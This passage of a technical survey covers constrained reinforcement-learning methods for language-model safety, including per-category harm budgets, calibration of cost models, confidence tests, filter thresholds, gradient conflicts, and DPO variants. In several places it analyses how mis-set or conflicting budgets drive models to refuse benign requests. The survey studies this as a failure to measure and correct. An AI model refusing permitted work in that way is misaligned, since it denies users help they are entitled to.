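The cancellation is complete only because the reward and the cost measure the same thing. In Safe RLHF, the reward measures helpfulness, so a larger multiplier would still shift the balance from helpfulness to safety. But on a prompt where all the answers are equally helpful, a single category cost would again produce the same advantages whatever its multiplier.

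### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

*SafeDojo* (2026) later used this fix to train robots under a safety budget, and *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) used it to enforce three constraints on how a vision-language model reasons. In the *Faithful GRPO* tests, the share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning fell from 24.5% to 1.7%.

Kancheti and colleagues also point out that if every answer in a group gets the same score on a constraint, subtracting the mean removes that constraint from the update. They present separate normalisation as a way round this, but a score that is identical across the group still becomes zero. This matters for rare harms. If a policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain both harmful and safe answers. In the other 92%, the constraint's score becomes zero, so its multiplier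 has no effect.

Han dealt with this by training only on prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers from the starting model. Of 598 candidates across 13 categories, 130 had at least one of each among four answers, and he trained on 120 of those. That averages about nine prompts per category, which is enough for one overall harm budget but very few for 13 separate ones.

Separate normalisation can also magnify meaningless differences. Suppose eight answers to a cooking question have estimated privacy risks between 0.001 and 0.002. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns that noise into advantages as large as those from a real privacy violation. With 14 category costs, a harmless prompt could add noise from all 14. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by using costs that are either 0 or 1, so the costs in a group without violations are all 0 and there are no differences to magnify.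 For continuous costs, a small minimum value for the denominator would help.

The fix also changes the problem that training solves, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing each cost by its own spread gives that cost a different weight on each prompt, so the final multipliers no longer measure how much reward would rise if a budget were loosened. Han tested subtracting the mean without dividing, which keeps the original weights. This reduced harm less than separate normalisation did, but the policy moved only about half as far from the reference policy.

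### Good rankings, wrong rates

When GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, the cost model only has to score the more harmful answers higher. The dual update compares the average cost with the budget, so the model also has to be calibrated, meaning that its average cost matches the true harm rate. A model can rank answers perfectly without being calibrated.

Suppose a cost model scores every harmful answer 0.6 and every safe answer 0.3. If 5% of answers are harmful, the average cost is 0.315. A developer who treats that average as the rate of harmful answers would measure 31.5% against a budget of 10%. The measured rate would still be 30% if the policy stopped giving harmful answers.

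Han works out where the multiplier ends up. Let b be the bias, the reported rate minus the true rate. The reported rate meets a budget d when the true rate is d − b, so the bias shifts the budget. The table shows the possible outcomes for a budget of 10%.

| Bias | True rate that appears to meet the budget | What happens to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 6% | It settles and holds harm at 6%, which is stricter than intended |
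| −8 points | 18% | If the true rate is already 12%, it falls to zero and the constraint switches off |
| +16 points | −6% | No policy can meet the budget, so it climbs to its cap and stays there |

In the last case, the cap determines how cautious the policy becomes, and the budget no longer matters.

To test these predictions, Han took probabilities from Jev, a model built to answer yes-or-no questions, and distorted them without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, inflated the costs, and the multipliers for both harm and refusal climbed to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Cubing the probabilities, which turns 0.5 into 0.125, deflated the costs. The harm multiplier then returned to zero in every run, and the harm rate on new prompts was 12.2%, no better than without a budget. With the undistorted probabilities, the harm rate was 7.5%.

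### Two budgets and a biased scorer

In the main experiment, Han trained the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-2B under two 10% budgets, one for substantive help with harmful requests and the other for refusals of legitimate ones. A general language model with 4 billion parameters and no special training for the task supplied the costs.

This scorer ranked harmful answers well. But on answers to legitimate requests, its average estimate of the refusal rate was 18%, while the labelled rate was 2%. This 16-point bias made a 10% refusal budget impossible to meet. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the policy away from refusing, which made the harm budget harder to meet.

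To correct the bias, Han had another language model label answers from an earlier training run. He then fitted a calibration map, a curve that converts the scorer's probabilities into observed rates without reversing their order. About 200 labels for each question reduced the bias to about one percentage point. Han used the corrected values in the penalties and the dual updates but kept the raw scores in the reward. The map has flat steps that give different answers the same value, so using it in the reward would have erased useful differences between them.

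The table shows the harm rate on 1,037 new adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Normalisation | No budget | Uncalibrated budgets | Calibrated budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Calibration accounted for most of the improvement under both methods, and the policy achieved this without refusing many more legitimate requests. Refusals on 100 held-out legitimate requests rose from 1.3% without a budget to 4.0% with calibrated budgets, and on a larger set of 400 they stayed at or below 2%.

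The training and test prompts were different, so the held-out rate of 4.8% does not show that training enforced the 10% budget precisely. In one calibrated run, the labelled harm rate over the last 20 training steps was 3.2%. It should have been close to 10% if the multiplier had settled, so the multiplier would probably have kept falling if training had continued past 80 steps.

Models that developers might use as category costs are often poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate safety classifiers it tested, gave unreliable probabilities and made many mistakes with more than 90% confidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, on BeaverTails. Even after training that reduced this error by 35% to 40%, it was between 0.23 and 0.29 for two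 versions of Llama Guard 3. This error differs from the bias b, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. But with errors that large, the bias could easily exceed a 5% budget.

### Different biases in different categories

Han used one budget for all harm, so the effect of separate category costs has to be inferred. Each category's cost model would have its own bias, so the limit enforced would differ from the one intended. Suppose a developer sets a 5% budget each for violence, fraud and privacy, and the cost models have biases of +3, −4 and +8 points. The constraints would then hold violence to 2%, allow fraud up to 9%, and require a privacy rate of −3%, which is impossible. The privacy multiplier would rise to its cap and might make the policy refuse harmless questions about personal data. With a single pooled cost, the same biases would partly cancel, leaving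 an overall bias of about 2.3 points if the three categories were equally common.

An error in one category could also affect the others. When Han calibrated only the refusal cost, in a single run without division by the spread, the harm rate fell from 12.7% to 8.1%. Calibrating only the harm cost brought it to 8.7%, and calibrating both brought it to 7.1%. Correcting the refusal cost alone therefore reduced harm more than correcting the harm cost alone. With many constraints, a developer who sees too much fraud might have to look for the cause in another category's cost model.

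Predicted probabilities are especially prone to bias in rare categories. Giving harmful examples extra weight in training helps a classifier detect them, but also inflates the probabilities. If harmful examples count ten times as much as safe ones, a well-fitted classifier will estimate a true risk of 1% as about 9%. A calibration map can correct this, but fitting one requires labeled answers. At 200 labels per category, 14 categories need 2,800, and a category with a 1% harm rate would have only about two harmful answers. Random variation alone could then shift the estimated rate by about 0.7 percentage points, a large error for a 1% budget.

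The bias can also change as the policy learns. In Han's experiment, the refusal bias stayed between 14 and 18 points throughout a run, but the harm bias, which started as a 24-point underestimate, changed as the policy did. Han therefore collected labels from a whole training run instead of only the starting model. Developers with many categories would need to check that each map still fits during training.

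Calibration cannot fix a cost model that does not detect a harm at all. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) analyses a system that sets its multiplier from measured costs but trains its policy on predicted ones. If the predictions miss an unsafe action, the multiplier can grow without limit while the policy stays unsafe, because no change in behaviour lowers the predicted cost. The same could happen to a language model if developers updated a fraud multiplier from human labels but trained the policy on a cost model that missed a certain type of fraud. If they also updated the multiplier from that cost model, as in Safe RLHF, the multiplier would stay low and the training logs would not show the problem.

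### Testing a budget on held-out prompts

Even an unbiased cost model gives only an estimate of the harm rate, because developers measure it on a limited number of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by adding a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a safety margin to the average cost. It then runs the trained model on the reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on the average cost:

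U = mean(c) + t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the n measured costs, and t is a factor that grows with the required confidence. If U is within the budget, the method returns the model; otherwise it reports no solution. At 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model that exceeds the budget is at most 10%.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model, and none of the models exceeded the limit. That is just enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. But all 30 models passed the safety test, so the test never caught an unsafe model in these runs. They also tried five cost limits from 0 to −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

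The guarantee covers the learned cost, not actual harm. The team trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that made zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in Safe RLHF. Many answers could therefore still be unsafe even when the team has high confidence that the average cost is below zero. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers can easily write prompts that don't.

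### More budgets, fewer answers for each

HC-RLHF uses one cost model, and its correction for multiple comparisons covers repeated checks during training, not several harm categories. How to extend the final test to K categories depends on what the developer wants to claim.

If a developer tests one finished model and releases it only if every category passes, no further correction is needed. A model that exceeds its fraud budget has at most a 10% chance of passing the fraud test, however many other tests there are. But developers often want to publish an upper limit for every category, or to test several models and release one that passes. Each additional limit or model adds another chance of a misleading result. With 14 independent limits at 90% confidence each, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 77%.

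The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. An overall error of 10% across 14 categories allows each test to be wrong only 0.7% of the time. This requires wider limits or larger samples.

Rare categories are affected most because they start with so few answers. The table shows the highest harm rate within a category that would still be consistent with finding no harmful answers in a test on 4,000 ordinary prompts.

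| Category's share of prompts | Answers tested | Limit for one category | Limit with correction for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 43.8% | 70.9% |

For the rarest category, even a perfect score would rule out almost none of the possible violation rates. Developers can write extra test prompts for it, and about 490 answers without a violation would establish an upper limit of 1% on the violation rate, even after the correction. But those prompts might not resemble the ones real users send.

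The formula in HC-RLHF would hide this problem if the category costs were 0 or 1. With no violations, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so U is zero whether there are four answers or 4,000. The formula assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for rare events in small samples. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs. That version is safer but harder to satisfy, because at 90% confidence it adds 1.7 percentage points to the measured rate with 4,000 answers and 17 points with 40.

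The pessimistic constraint during training has a similar drawback. Under the team's settings (batches of 128 answers and 4,000 reserved prompts), the average cost plus about half a standard deviation must stay within the budget. If a category's cost is either 0 or 1 and its budget is 5%, the policy would have to lower its measured harm rate to about 0.7%.

### Setting several thresholds after training

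Developers can also control a model's answers with filters, without retraining the model. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set several filter thresholds together. Each answer goes through the filters in a fixed order. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold replaces the answer, for example with a refusal.

Unlike the budgets in Safe RLHF, those in MultiRisk limit the average cost of the replacements each filter makes, such as the unhelpfulness of a refusal. They do not limit the harm that gets through. The algorithm sets the thresholds one after another, each as strictly as its budget allows, and this order removes the need for a Bonferroni correction.

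Joshi and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with three filters. The first averaged Llama Guard 3's probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. The second did the same for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, and the third measured how uncertain the model was about its answer. They used 500 examples to set the thresholds and 500 to test them, and the average costs came close to their budgets. The method also did better on its main objective than an alternative that used a Bonferroni correction.

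This is one of the few experiments with separate budgets for groups of harm categories, although it does not train the policy. Because scores are averaged within each group, a low score in one category can still offset a high score in another. For example, an answer with a 90% probability of encouraging self-harm and no sign of the other two harms in the group scores only 0.3.

MultiRisk's guarantee is also weaker than HC-RLHF's. It holds on average over samples of data, so the thresholds from any one sample may exceed a budget. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, guarantees of this type allow occasional violations in exchange for tighter limits on average.

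To account for limited data, the algorithm adds one imaginary example with the highest possible cost. With 500 examples and a maximum cost of 1, this raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. With 40 examples, it adds 2.4 points, so no threshold that lets the filter act could meet a 2% budget.

Joshi and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 examples in which a loss of 90 occurred 1% of the time. About 82% of samples that size don't include that loss. A simpler version of the method, without the imaginary example, had an average loss of 0.67 against a budget of 0.23. The full method kept the loss at zero by setting the threshold so high that the filter never acted. In a safety filter, that would keep the loss from refusals within budget by letting every harmful answer through.

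## When constraints conflict or repeat each other

A set of constraints can fail even when every cost model is accurate. The cost models for two harm categories may penalise mostly the same answers, so that training counts one harm twice. Two constraints may also require opposite changes, and sometimes no policy can meet both. Most experiments on these problems use simulated robots, or broad goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so they provide only indirect evidence about harm categories.

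### Redundant and conflicting gradients

The gradient of an average cost is the change to the model's weights that would raise that cost fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare the gradients of two costs by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With C_k for the average cost E[c_k], a pair of constraints is

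redundant if cos(∇C_i, ∇C_j) ≥ κ

conflicting if cos(∇C_i, ∇C_j) ≤ −τ

where developers choose the cut-offs κ and τ. Both properties depend on the current policy, so a pair that conflicts early in training may not conflict later.

Gradient shaping (GradS) filters the constraints before each policy update. It shuffles them, keeps the first, and keeps each later one only if it neither repeats nor conflicts with any already kept. It then picks one of the kept constraints at random and uses its gradient, scaled by the constraint's multiplier and by the share of constraints kept.

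Yao and colleagues tested GradS on a simulated ball, car and drone that earned reward for following a circular path. One version of the task limited boundary crossings and high speed. These limits overlap because fast robots tend to leave the course. Another version added a limit on low speed, which conflicts with the limit on high speed. For PPO with multipliers, each cell in the table shows the reward, then the worst cost as a multiple of its budget, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

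| Robot and number of constraints | All gradients summed | One at random | Most violated only | GradS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 | 260; 0.88 | 288; 1.85 | 245; 1.16 | 272; 1.03 |
| Car, 2 | 137; 0.61 | 233; 1.85 | 166; 0.81 | 221; 1.04 |
| Drone, 2 | 138; 0.80 | 186; 0.98 | 164; 0.98 | 253; 0.88 |
| Ball, 3 | 41; 1.02 | 339; 1.85 | 29; 1.84 | 214; 0.98 |
| Car, 3 | 18; 3.13 | 211; 1.85 | −7; 5.99 | 199; 0.62 |
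| Drone, 3 | 257; 1.54 | 427; 1.92 | 216; 1.52 | 416; 0.97 |

Summing the gradients, as a direct extension of Safe RLHF would, made the car and drone too cautious when the constraints overlapped. With the low-speed limit added, the car earned almost no reward and still went three times over budget. GradS never exceeded the limits by more than 4% in any of the six tasks. In a further test on the ball, the team added speed limits and boundaries similar to the existing ones. GradS performed consistently as the number of constraints grew, but neither summing the gradients nor following only the worst violation produced safe policies.

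The method would take a lot of memory and computation with language models. Each gradient is as large as the model itself, and 14 categories would need 14 gradients and up to 91 comparisons per update. The random choice also weakens every constraint. Averaged over many updates, a constraint that always passes the filter acts with only 1/K of its multiplier, so with 14 categories the multipliers would have to grow about 14 times larger to have the same effect.

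The similarity test also ignores the multipliers. If a constraint with a multiplier of zero comes first in the shuffled order, GradS can keep it and discard a redundant one that is over its limit, so that update enforces neither. Discarding constraints also weakens the convergence bound, which contains a term that grows with the number discarded and does not shrink with longer training.

Later work has mostly studied control tasks. *CORMA* (2026) describes an alternative by Kim and colleagues that uses all the constraint gradients together to project an unsafe policy back into the permitted set. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) discusses GradS alongside PCGrad, a method that removes only the part of a gradient that opposes another. It also notes that ordinary multipliers reweight the objectives but do not directly address opposing gradient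 directions.

### One harm counted twice

Suppose a developer includes the same cost twice, with the same budget. The Lagrangian then contains the term (λ_1 + λ_2) · (E[c] − d), so only the sum of the two multipliers affects the policy. Values of 4 and 0 have the same effect as 2 and 2. Duplicating the constraint doesn't change the best policy, but the same excess changes both multipliers, so their sum moves twice as far in each update as a single multiplier would.

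Suppose every prompt is like the privacy prompts in the earlier two-category example, so the harm rate is σ(3 − λ) and meeting a 20% budget requires a total multiplier of about 4.39. With a step size of 6 and a policy that adapts fully after each update, the harm rates after the first three updates are 18.0%, 19.8% and 20.0% with one copy of the constraint, and 0.2%, 2.5% and 17.4% with two copies.

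The overshoot makes the policy too cautious because multipliers can rise faster than they fall. With a 5% budget, the harm rate can be up to 95 percentage points over the limit but at most five points under it. A multiplier that climbs too high in a few updates may need many more to come down, and until it does, the policy refuses more than necessary. The optimistic update in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* should damp this overshoot. Merging the copies of a constraint, or dividing the step size by the number of copies, would deal with it directly.

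Duplicate constraints also make the multipliers a misleading guide to which budget is worth loosening. If two copies share a multiplier of 4.39, loosening one budget gains nothing, because the other still imposes the same limit.

Constraints can be redundant even when no two categories resemble each other. Latham and Moharrami show that the dual function curves upward in every direction only if no weighted combination of the costs is constant across the answers to each prompt. A developer breaks this condition by keeping an overall harm cost equal to the sum of the category costs. The best policy is still unique, but many sets of multipliers may lead to it.

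Real harm categories overlap only partly. The correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime in PKU-SafeRLHF gives a rough idea of the effect. If the two costs varied equally and had that correlation among answers to the same prompt, raising both multipliers together would reduce each harm 1.55 times as fast as raising that harm's multiplier alone. The gap between the two harm rates would respond only 0.45 times as strongly as it would if the costs were unrelated. Training would therefore tend to overshoot on financial crime as a whole and be slow to correct an imbalance between the two kinds.

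Partial overlap also changes the final policy. With two multipliers of 2 and β = 1, an answer with one label becomes about 7 times less likely relative to a safe answer, and an answer with both becomes about 55 times less likely. So the number of labels acts as an unintended severity weight. A minor scam that annotators give three labels could receive a larger penalty than a serious threat with only one.

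### Budgets that no policy can meet

Two reasonable limits can be impossible to meet together. Suppose a model cannot tell certain harmful prompts from benign ones and answers the same share p of each. The harm rate on the harmful prompts is p, and the over-refusal rate on the benign prompts is 1 − p. The two rates always add up to 100%, so the model cannot meet a 10% limit on both.

Suppose also that answering and refusing earn the same reward and that training starts at p = 0.5. Both rates are 40 percentage points over budget, so both multipliers rise by the same amount. Their opposing effects on p cancel, and the policy does not change. The multipliers keep growing until they reach a cap, if there is one.

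If the reward favours answering, p still ends up at 0.5, because the multipliers diverge until both constraints are equally far over budget. The developer's step sizes, a technical setting, can shift this point and so change the tradeoff between harm and refusal. If the harm multiplier's step size is three times the refusal multiplier's, the policy settles at p = 0.3.

Two budgets that can't both be met can also weaken limits that were working, if developers divide the combined score by 1 + Σ_k λ_k. A privacy multiplier of 4 makes up 80% of that divisor when it is the only multiplier, but less than 4% once the harm and refusal multipliers for another topic reach 50 each.

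Slater's condition rules out incompatible constraints by requiring that at least one policy be under every budget at the same time, with some room to spare. It is not enough for one policy to meet the harm budget and another to meet the refusal budget. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relies on this condition especially heavily, since its method keeps every policy used in training within all the harm limits and so needs a suitable policy to start from.

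Better recognition of harmful prompts makes budgets easier to satisfy. If the model identifies 80% of the prompts correctly and the other 20% look identical, the harm and over-refusal rates can add up to as little as 20%. The model can then just meet a 10% budget for each, and higher accuracy leaves slack.

Splitting constraints by category can hide a conflict between harm and refusal limits or expose it, depending on whether the refusal limit is split too. Suppose there are ten equally common topics and the model confuses harmful and benign prompts only on cybersecurity. A 10% harm budget for that topic forces the model to refuse at least 90% of benign cybersecurity questions. Those refusals add only nine percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so the model can still meet a single 10% refusal budget. If each topic also has its own 10% refusal budget, the model can't meet both cybersecurity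 limits, but the rising multipliers at least show where it fails.

### Whether harms conflict with each other

Refusing every request normally satisfies all the harm constraints at once, so Slater's condition holds easily if the limits cover only harm and the cost models score refusals correctly. The limits become impossible to satisfy together mainly when harm limits are combined with a ceiling on refusals or a minimum level of helpfulness.

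Harm constraints can still conflict during training. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers: a refusal that earns no reward, an answer that violates privacy and earns a reward of 2, and an answer that assists fraud and also earns 2. In this example, β = 1 and the reference policy chooses each answer with equal probability.

| Privacy multiplier | Fraud multiplier | Refusal | Privacy violation | Fraud |
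|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 12% | 2% | 87% |
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Raising only the privacy multiplier moves most of the harm into fraud. Once the fraud multiplier rises as well, the policy mostly refuses. The gradients conflict, but the policy can meet both budgets if the developer allows enough refusals. A filter like GradS could slow this process by dropping one of the two constraints at each step.

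Constraints would conflict more deeply if refusing caused harm. Someone who asks what to do after an overdose may be worse off with a refusal than with an answer that discusses drugs, and someone planning to leave a violent partner may need information that resembles advice on evading surveillance. A limit on physical harm could then require an answer that a drugs or privacy limit discourages. Searches up to December 2026 found no training experiment that measured harm from withholding crisis or safety information.

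Current cost models would probably miss the harm of refusing to answer a question about an overdose. The BeaverTails categories describe what an answer contains, not what it leaves out, so a cost model trained on those labels would give the refusal a low score in every category. To capture the harm, developers would need labels for dangerous omissions, and refusal would then no longer satisfy every constraint.

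Helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained only for helpfulness beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. With Safe RLHF, the figure was 76.5%, and the average reward was also higher, at 4.05 compared with 2.78. But adding a constraint cannot raise the best achievable value of the same objective, so the helpfulness-only run may have stopped short of its optimum or used different settings. The result is therefore weak evidence about how far the two goals agree when training strongly optimizes for either.

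In the experiment closest to the harm-and-refusal illustration, the two limits were compatible. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a minimum probability of refusing each unsafe prompt and a maximum probability of refusing each safe one. The model refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with limits on averages, or with the baseline methods, lowered the win rate by 9%. The unsafe training prompts came from BeaverTails and the safe ones from the general instruction set Alpaca, which are easy to tell apart. Benign questions about weapons, drugs or hacking would be a harder test of whether the limits conflict.

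### What to give up when budgets clash

Developers can rank the limits by importance. Under a strict priority order, training first meets the most important limit, then gets as close as it can to meeting the next without exceeding the first. This suits severe harm, but it allows no trade-offs, so a tiny improvement in the top category can justify any number of refusals.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a milder form of priority. Its reward puts safety first on harmful prompts. On benign prompts it also counts utility and honesty, and it takes the minimum of the scores so that a safe but useless refusal cannot score well. The method penalizes moving away from the original model only on benign prompts. This design limits what is lost by putting safety first, but it depends on correctly labelling the training prompts as harmful or benign.

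Another option is to let training loosen the budgets at a price. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) sets out the formula for this approach, called resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023. Applied to harm categories, with an allowance u_k for each, it becomes

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (γ/2) · Σ_k u_k²

subject to E[c_k] ≤ d_k + u_k for every k

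The best allowance is u_k = λ_k / γ, where γ controls how strict the limits are. As the multiplier λ_k rises, its limit loosens, which keeps the multiplier from growing forever. This is useful because developers can rarely predict how tightening one constraint will affect the rest, as *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) points out.

The drawback is that the largest allowances go to the limits that reduce reward the most. In the two-category example, where privacy needs the larger multiplier, 20% budgets and γ = 100 would let violence harm settle at about 24% and privacy harm at about 28%. Developers could counter this by penalizing overruns more heavily in severe categories. Duplicating a limit shrinks its allowance, because the two copies share one multiplier and each receives about half the allowance.

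In their language model experiment, Hounie and colleagues measured what is lost by relaxing the constraints. The table shows how far each model moved from a helpful but unsafe reference model, measured as KL divergence, and the share of its answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that a cost model scored as harmless.

| Type of limit | KL divergence | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| On the average, two settings | 0.37 and 5 | 53% and 78% |
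| On every prompt | 0.2 | 96% |
| On every prompt, relaxed at a price of 20 | 0.12 | 77% |
| On every prompt, relaxed at a price of 10 | 0.087 | 60% |

Relaxing the constraints kept the model closer to the helpful reference, but with the lower penalty for relaxation, it reduced safety by 36 percentage points. These constraints applied to individual prompts, so it remains unclear how much safety would be lost by relaxing a few category budgets instead.

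Fixed penalties also relax the budgets, though less visibly. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that capping the multipliers is equivalent to penalizing each unit of violation at a constant rate. A constant rate tends to loosen only a few constraints, whereas the squared penalty loosens every constraint with a positive multiplier. Pandit and colleagues also use a constant rate, applying a fixed weight to any excess over the budget. They prove that the excess stays below ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The proof compares the result with the best policy that meets the budget, so it gives no guarantee when no such policy exists.

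The remedies lead to very different policies when the model cannot tell harmful prompts from benign ones. The table shows the results for the earlier illustration, with 10% budgets, β = 1, a reward of 1 for answering and a reference policy that answers half of the prompts.

| Remedy | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned multipliers, equal step sizes | 50% | 50% |
| Harm budget first | 10% | 90% |
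| Relaxed budgets, γ = 10 for both | 54% | 46% |
| Relaxed budgets, γ = 40 for harm and 10 for refusal | 30% | 70% |
| Fixed penalties of 5 for both | 73% | 27% |
| Fixed penalties of 10 for harm and 5 for refusal | 10% | 90% |

Equal fixed penalties cancel out because each point of harm avoided adds a point of over-refusal, so the outcome depends on the reward. Doubling the harm penalty puts the constraints in a priority order, with harm first. Relaxed budgets respond more gradually, which makes them easier to adjust, but none of these remedies makes up for the model's inability to distinguish the prompts.

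### Conflict-aware gradients for preference data

Developers can also look for an update that improves performance on several goals at once. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with RACO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs without a reward or cost model. Each goal i has its own preference loss, with gradient g_i, and a weight w_i that the developer sets.

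RACO starts from the weighted sum g_0 = Σ_i w_i · g_i. It then searches near g_0 for the direction that most helps whichever goal would improve least, following an earlier method called CAGrad. The search gives each goal a correction weight p_i, and RACO cuts any p_i that exceeds w_i. The final update is

g_0 + c · ‖g_0‖ · G / ‖G‖, where G = Σ_i min(p_i, w_i) · g_i

and c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the search returns correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes them to 0.3 and 0.2, so the less important goal's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. Without clipping, CAGrad often put too much weight on that goal.

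The team first trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was longer, so the two goals conflicted. When one goal had more weight, two competing methods generally improved on that goal but got worse on the other, while RACO improved on both.

The safety experiment used helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the competing methods on four models and was told to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons in each of the eight match-ups. With equal weights, its win rate ranged from 47% to 71% and was above 50% in five of the eight. When harmlessness had a weight of 0.8, its win rate fell to 43% in one match-up. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO's answers there were slightly less harmless but much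 more helpful.

RACO uses weights instead of budgets, so it does not guarantee, for example, that privacy violations stay below 2%. Its convergence proof shows that training settles at a point where the weighted sum of the losses has zero gradient, as ordinary weighted training also does. RACO's correction can lead to a better such point, or reach one sooner, but it does not change which points count as solutions. Developers would also need per-category comparisons, which BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF lack.

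## Per-category constraints in direct preference training

Like RACO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, and researchers have since added safety constraints to it in several ways. Most of these methods use a single measure of harm, but Cat-DPO, from April 2026, has a constraint for each harm category.

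### A loss on pairs of answers

DPO starts from the formula for the best RLHF policy, which is π_ref reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

A policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for each answer. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the difference between the implied rewards is

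m = β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

and the Bradley-Terry model turns this gap into the DPO loss, −log σ(m). Training lowers the loss by widening the gap. It uses only stored pairs, so the policy does not have to write any answers along the way.

This saves a lot of computation, but the loss does not measure what the policy would generate on its own. The gap can also widen while both answers become less likely. If the probability of the safe answer halves and the probability of the harmful one falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, m grows by β · ln 50. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may also be harmful.

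### What a margin adds

A margin Δ makes the loss demand a wider gap:

−log σ( m − Δ )

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) traces this form to two methods from 2024, ODPO and SimPO, neither of which was designed for safety constraints. In ordinary DPO, a pair's pull on the policy is proportional to σ(−m), which shrinks as the gap m widens. With a margin Δ, it becomes proportional to σ(Δ − m). The table shows the effect of a margin of 3.

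| Current gap m | Pull without a margin | Pull with a margin of 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong answer strongly favoured) | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.05 times |
| 0 (no change from π_ref) | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 10.5 times |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 19 times |

The margin mainly keeps gradients from shrinking on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. It has little effect on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong, because their gradient weight is already close to its maximum. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOG-DPO* that this weight changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. A larger margin for a rare category therefore adds no variety to its data, just as extra weight on rare examples adds none.

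### Relabelling pairs with a multiplier

The first attempts to constrain DPO kept the multiplier from Safe RLHF. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) puts the multiplier into the training data. Its method, C-DPO, uses trained reward and cost models to score each stored answer as r − λ · c. It then samples a winner for each pair from the Bradley-Terry model, as the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues does.

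Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The more harmful answer wins 69% of the time with λ = 0.4 and 27% of the time with λ = 1. After running DPO on the relabelled pairs, C-DPO estimates the new policy's average cost, adjusts λ and starts again.

Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with a budget of zero, using five answers to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. "Beaver-v1" in the table is the Peking University team's model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

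| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

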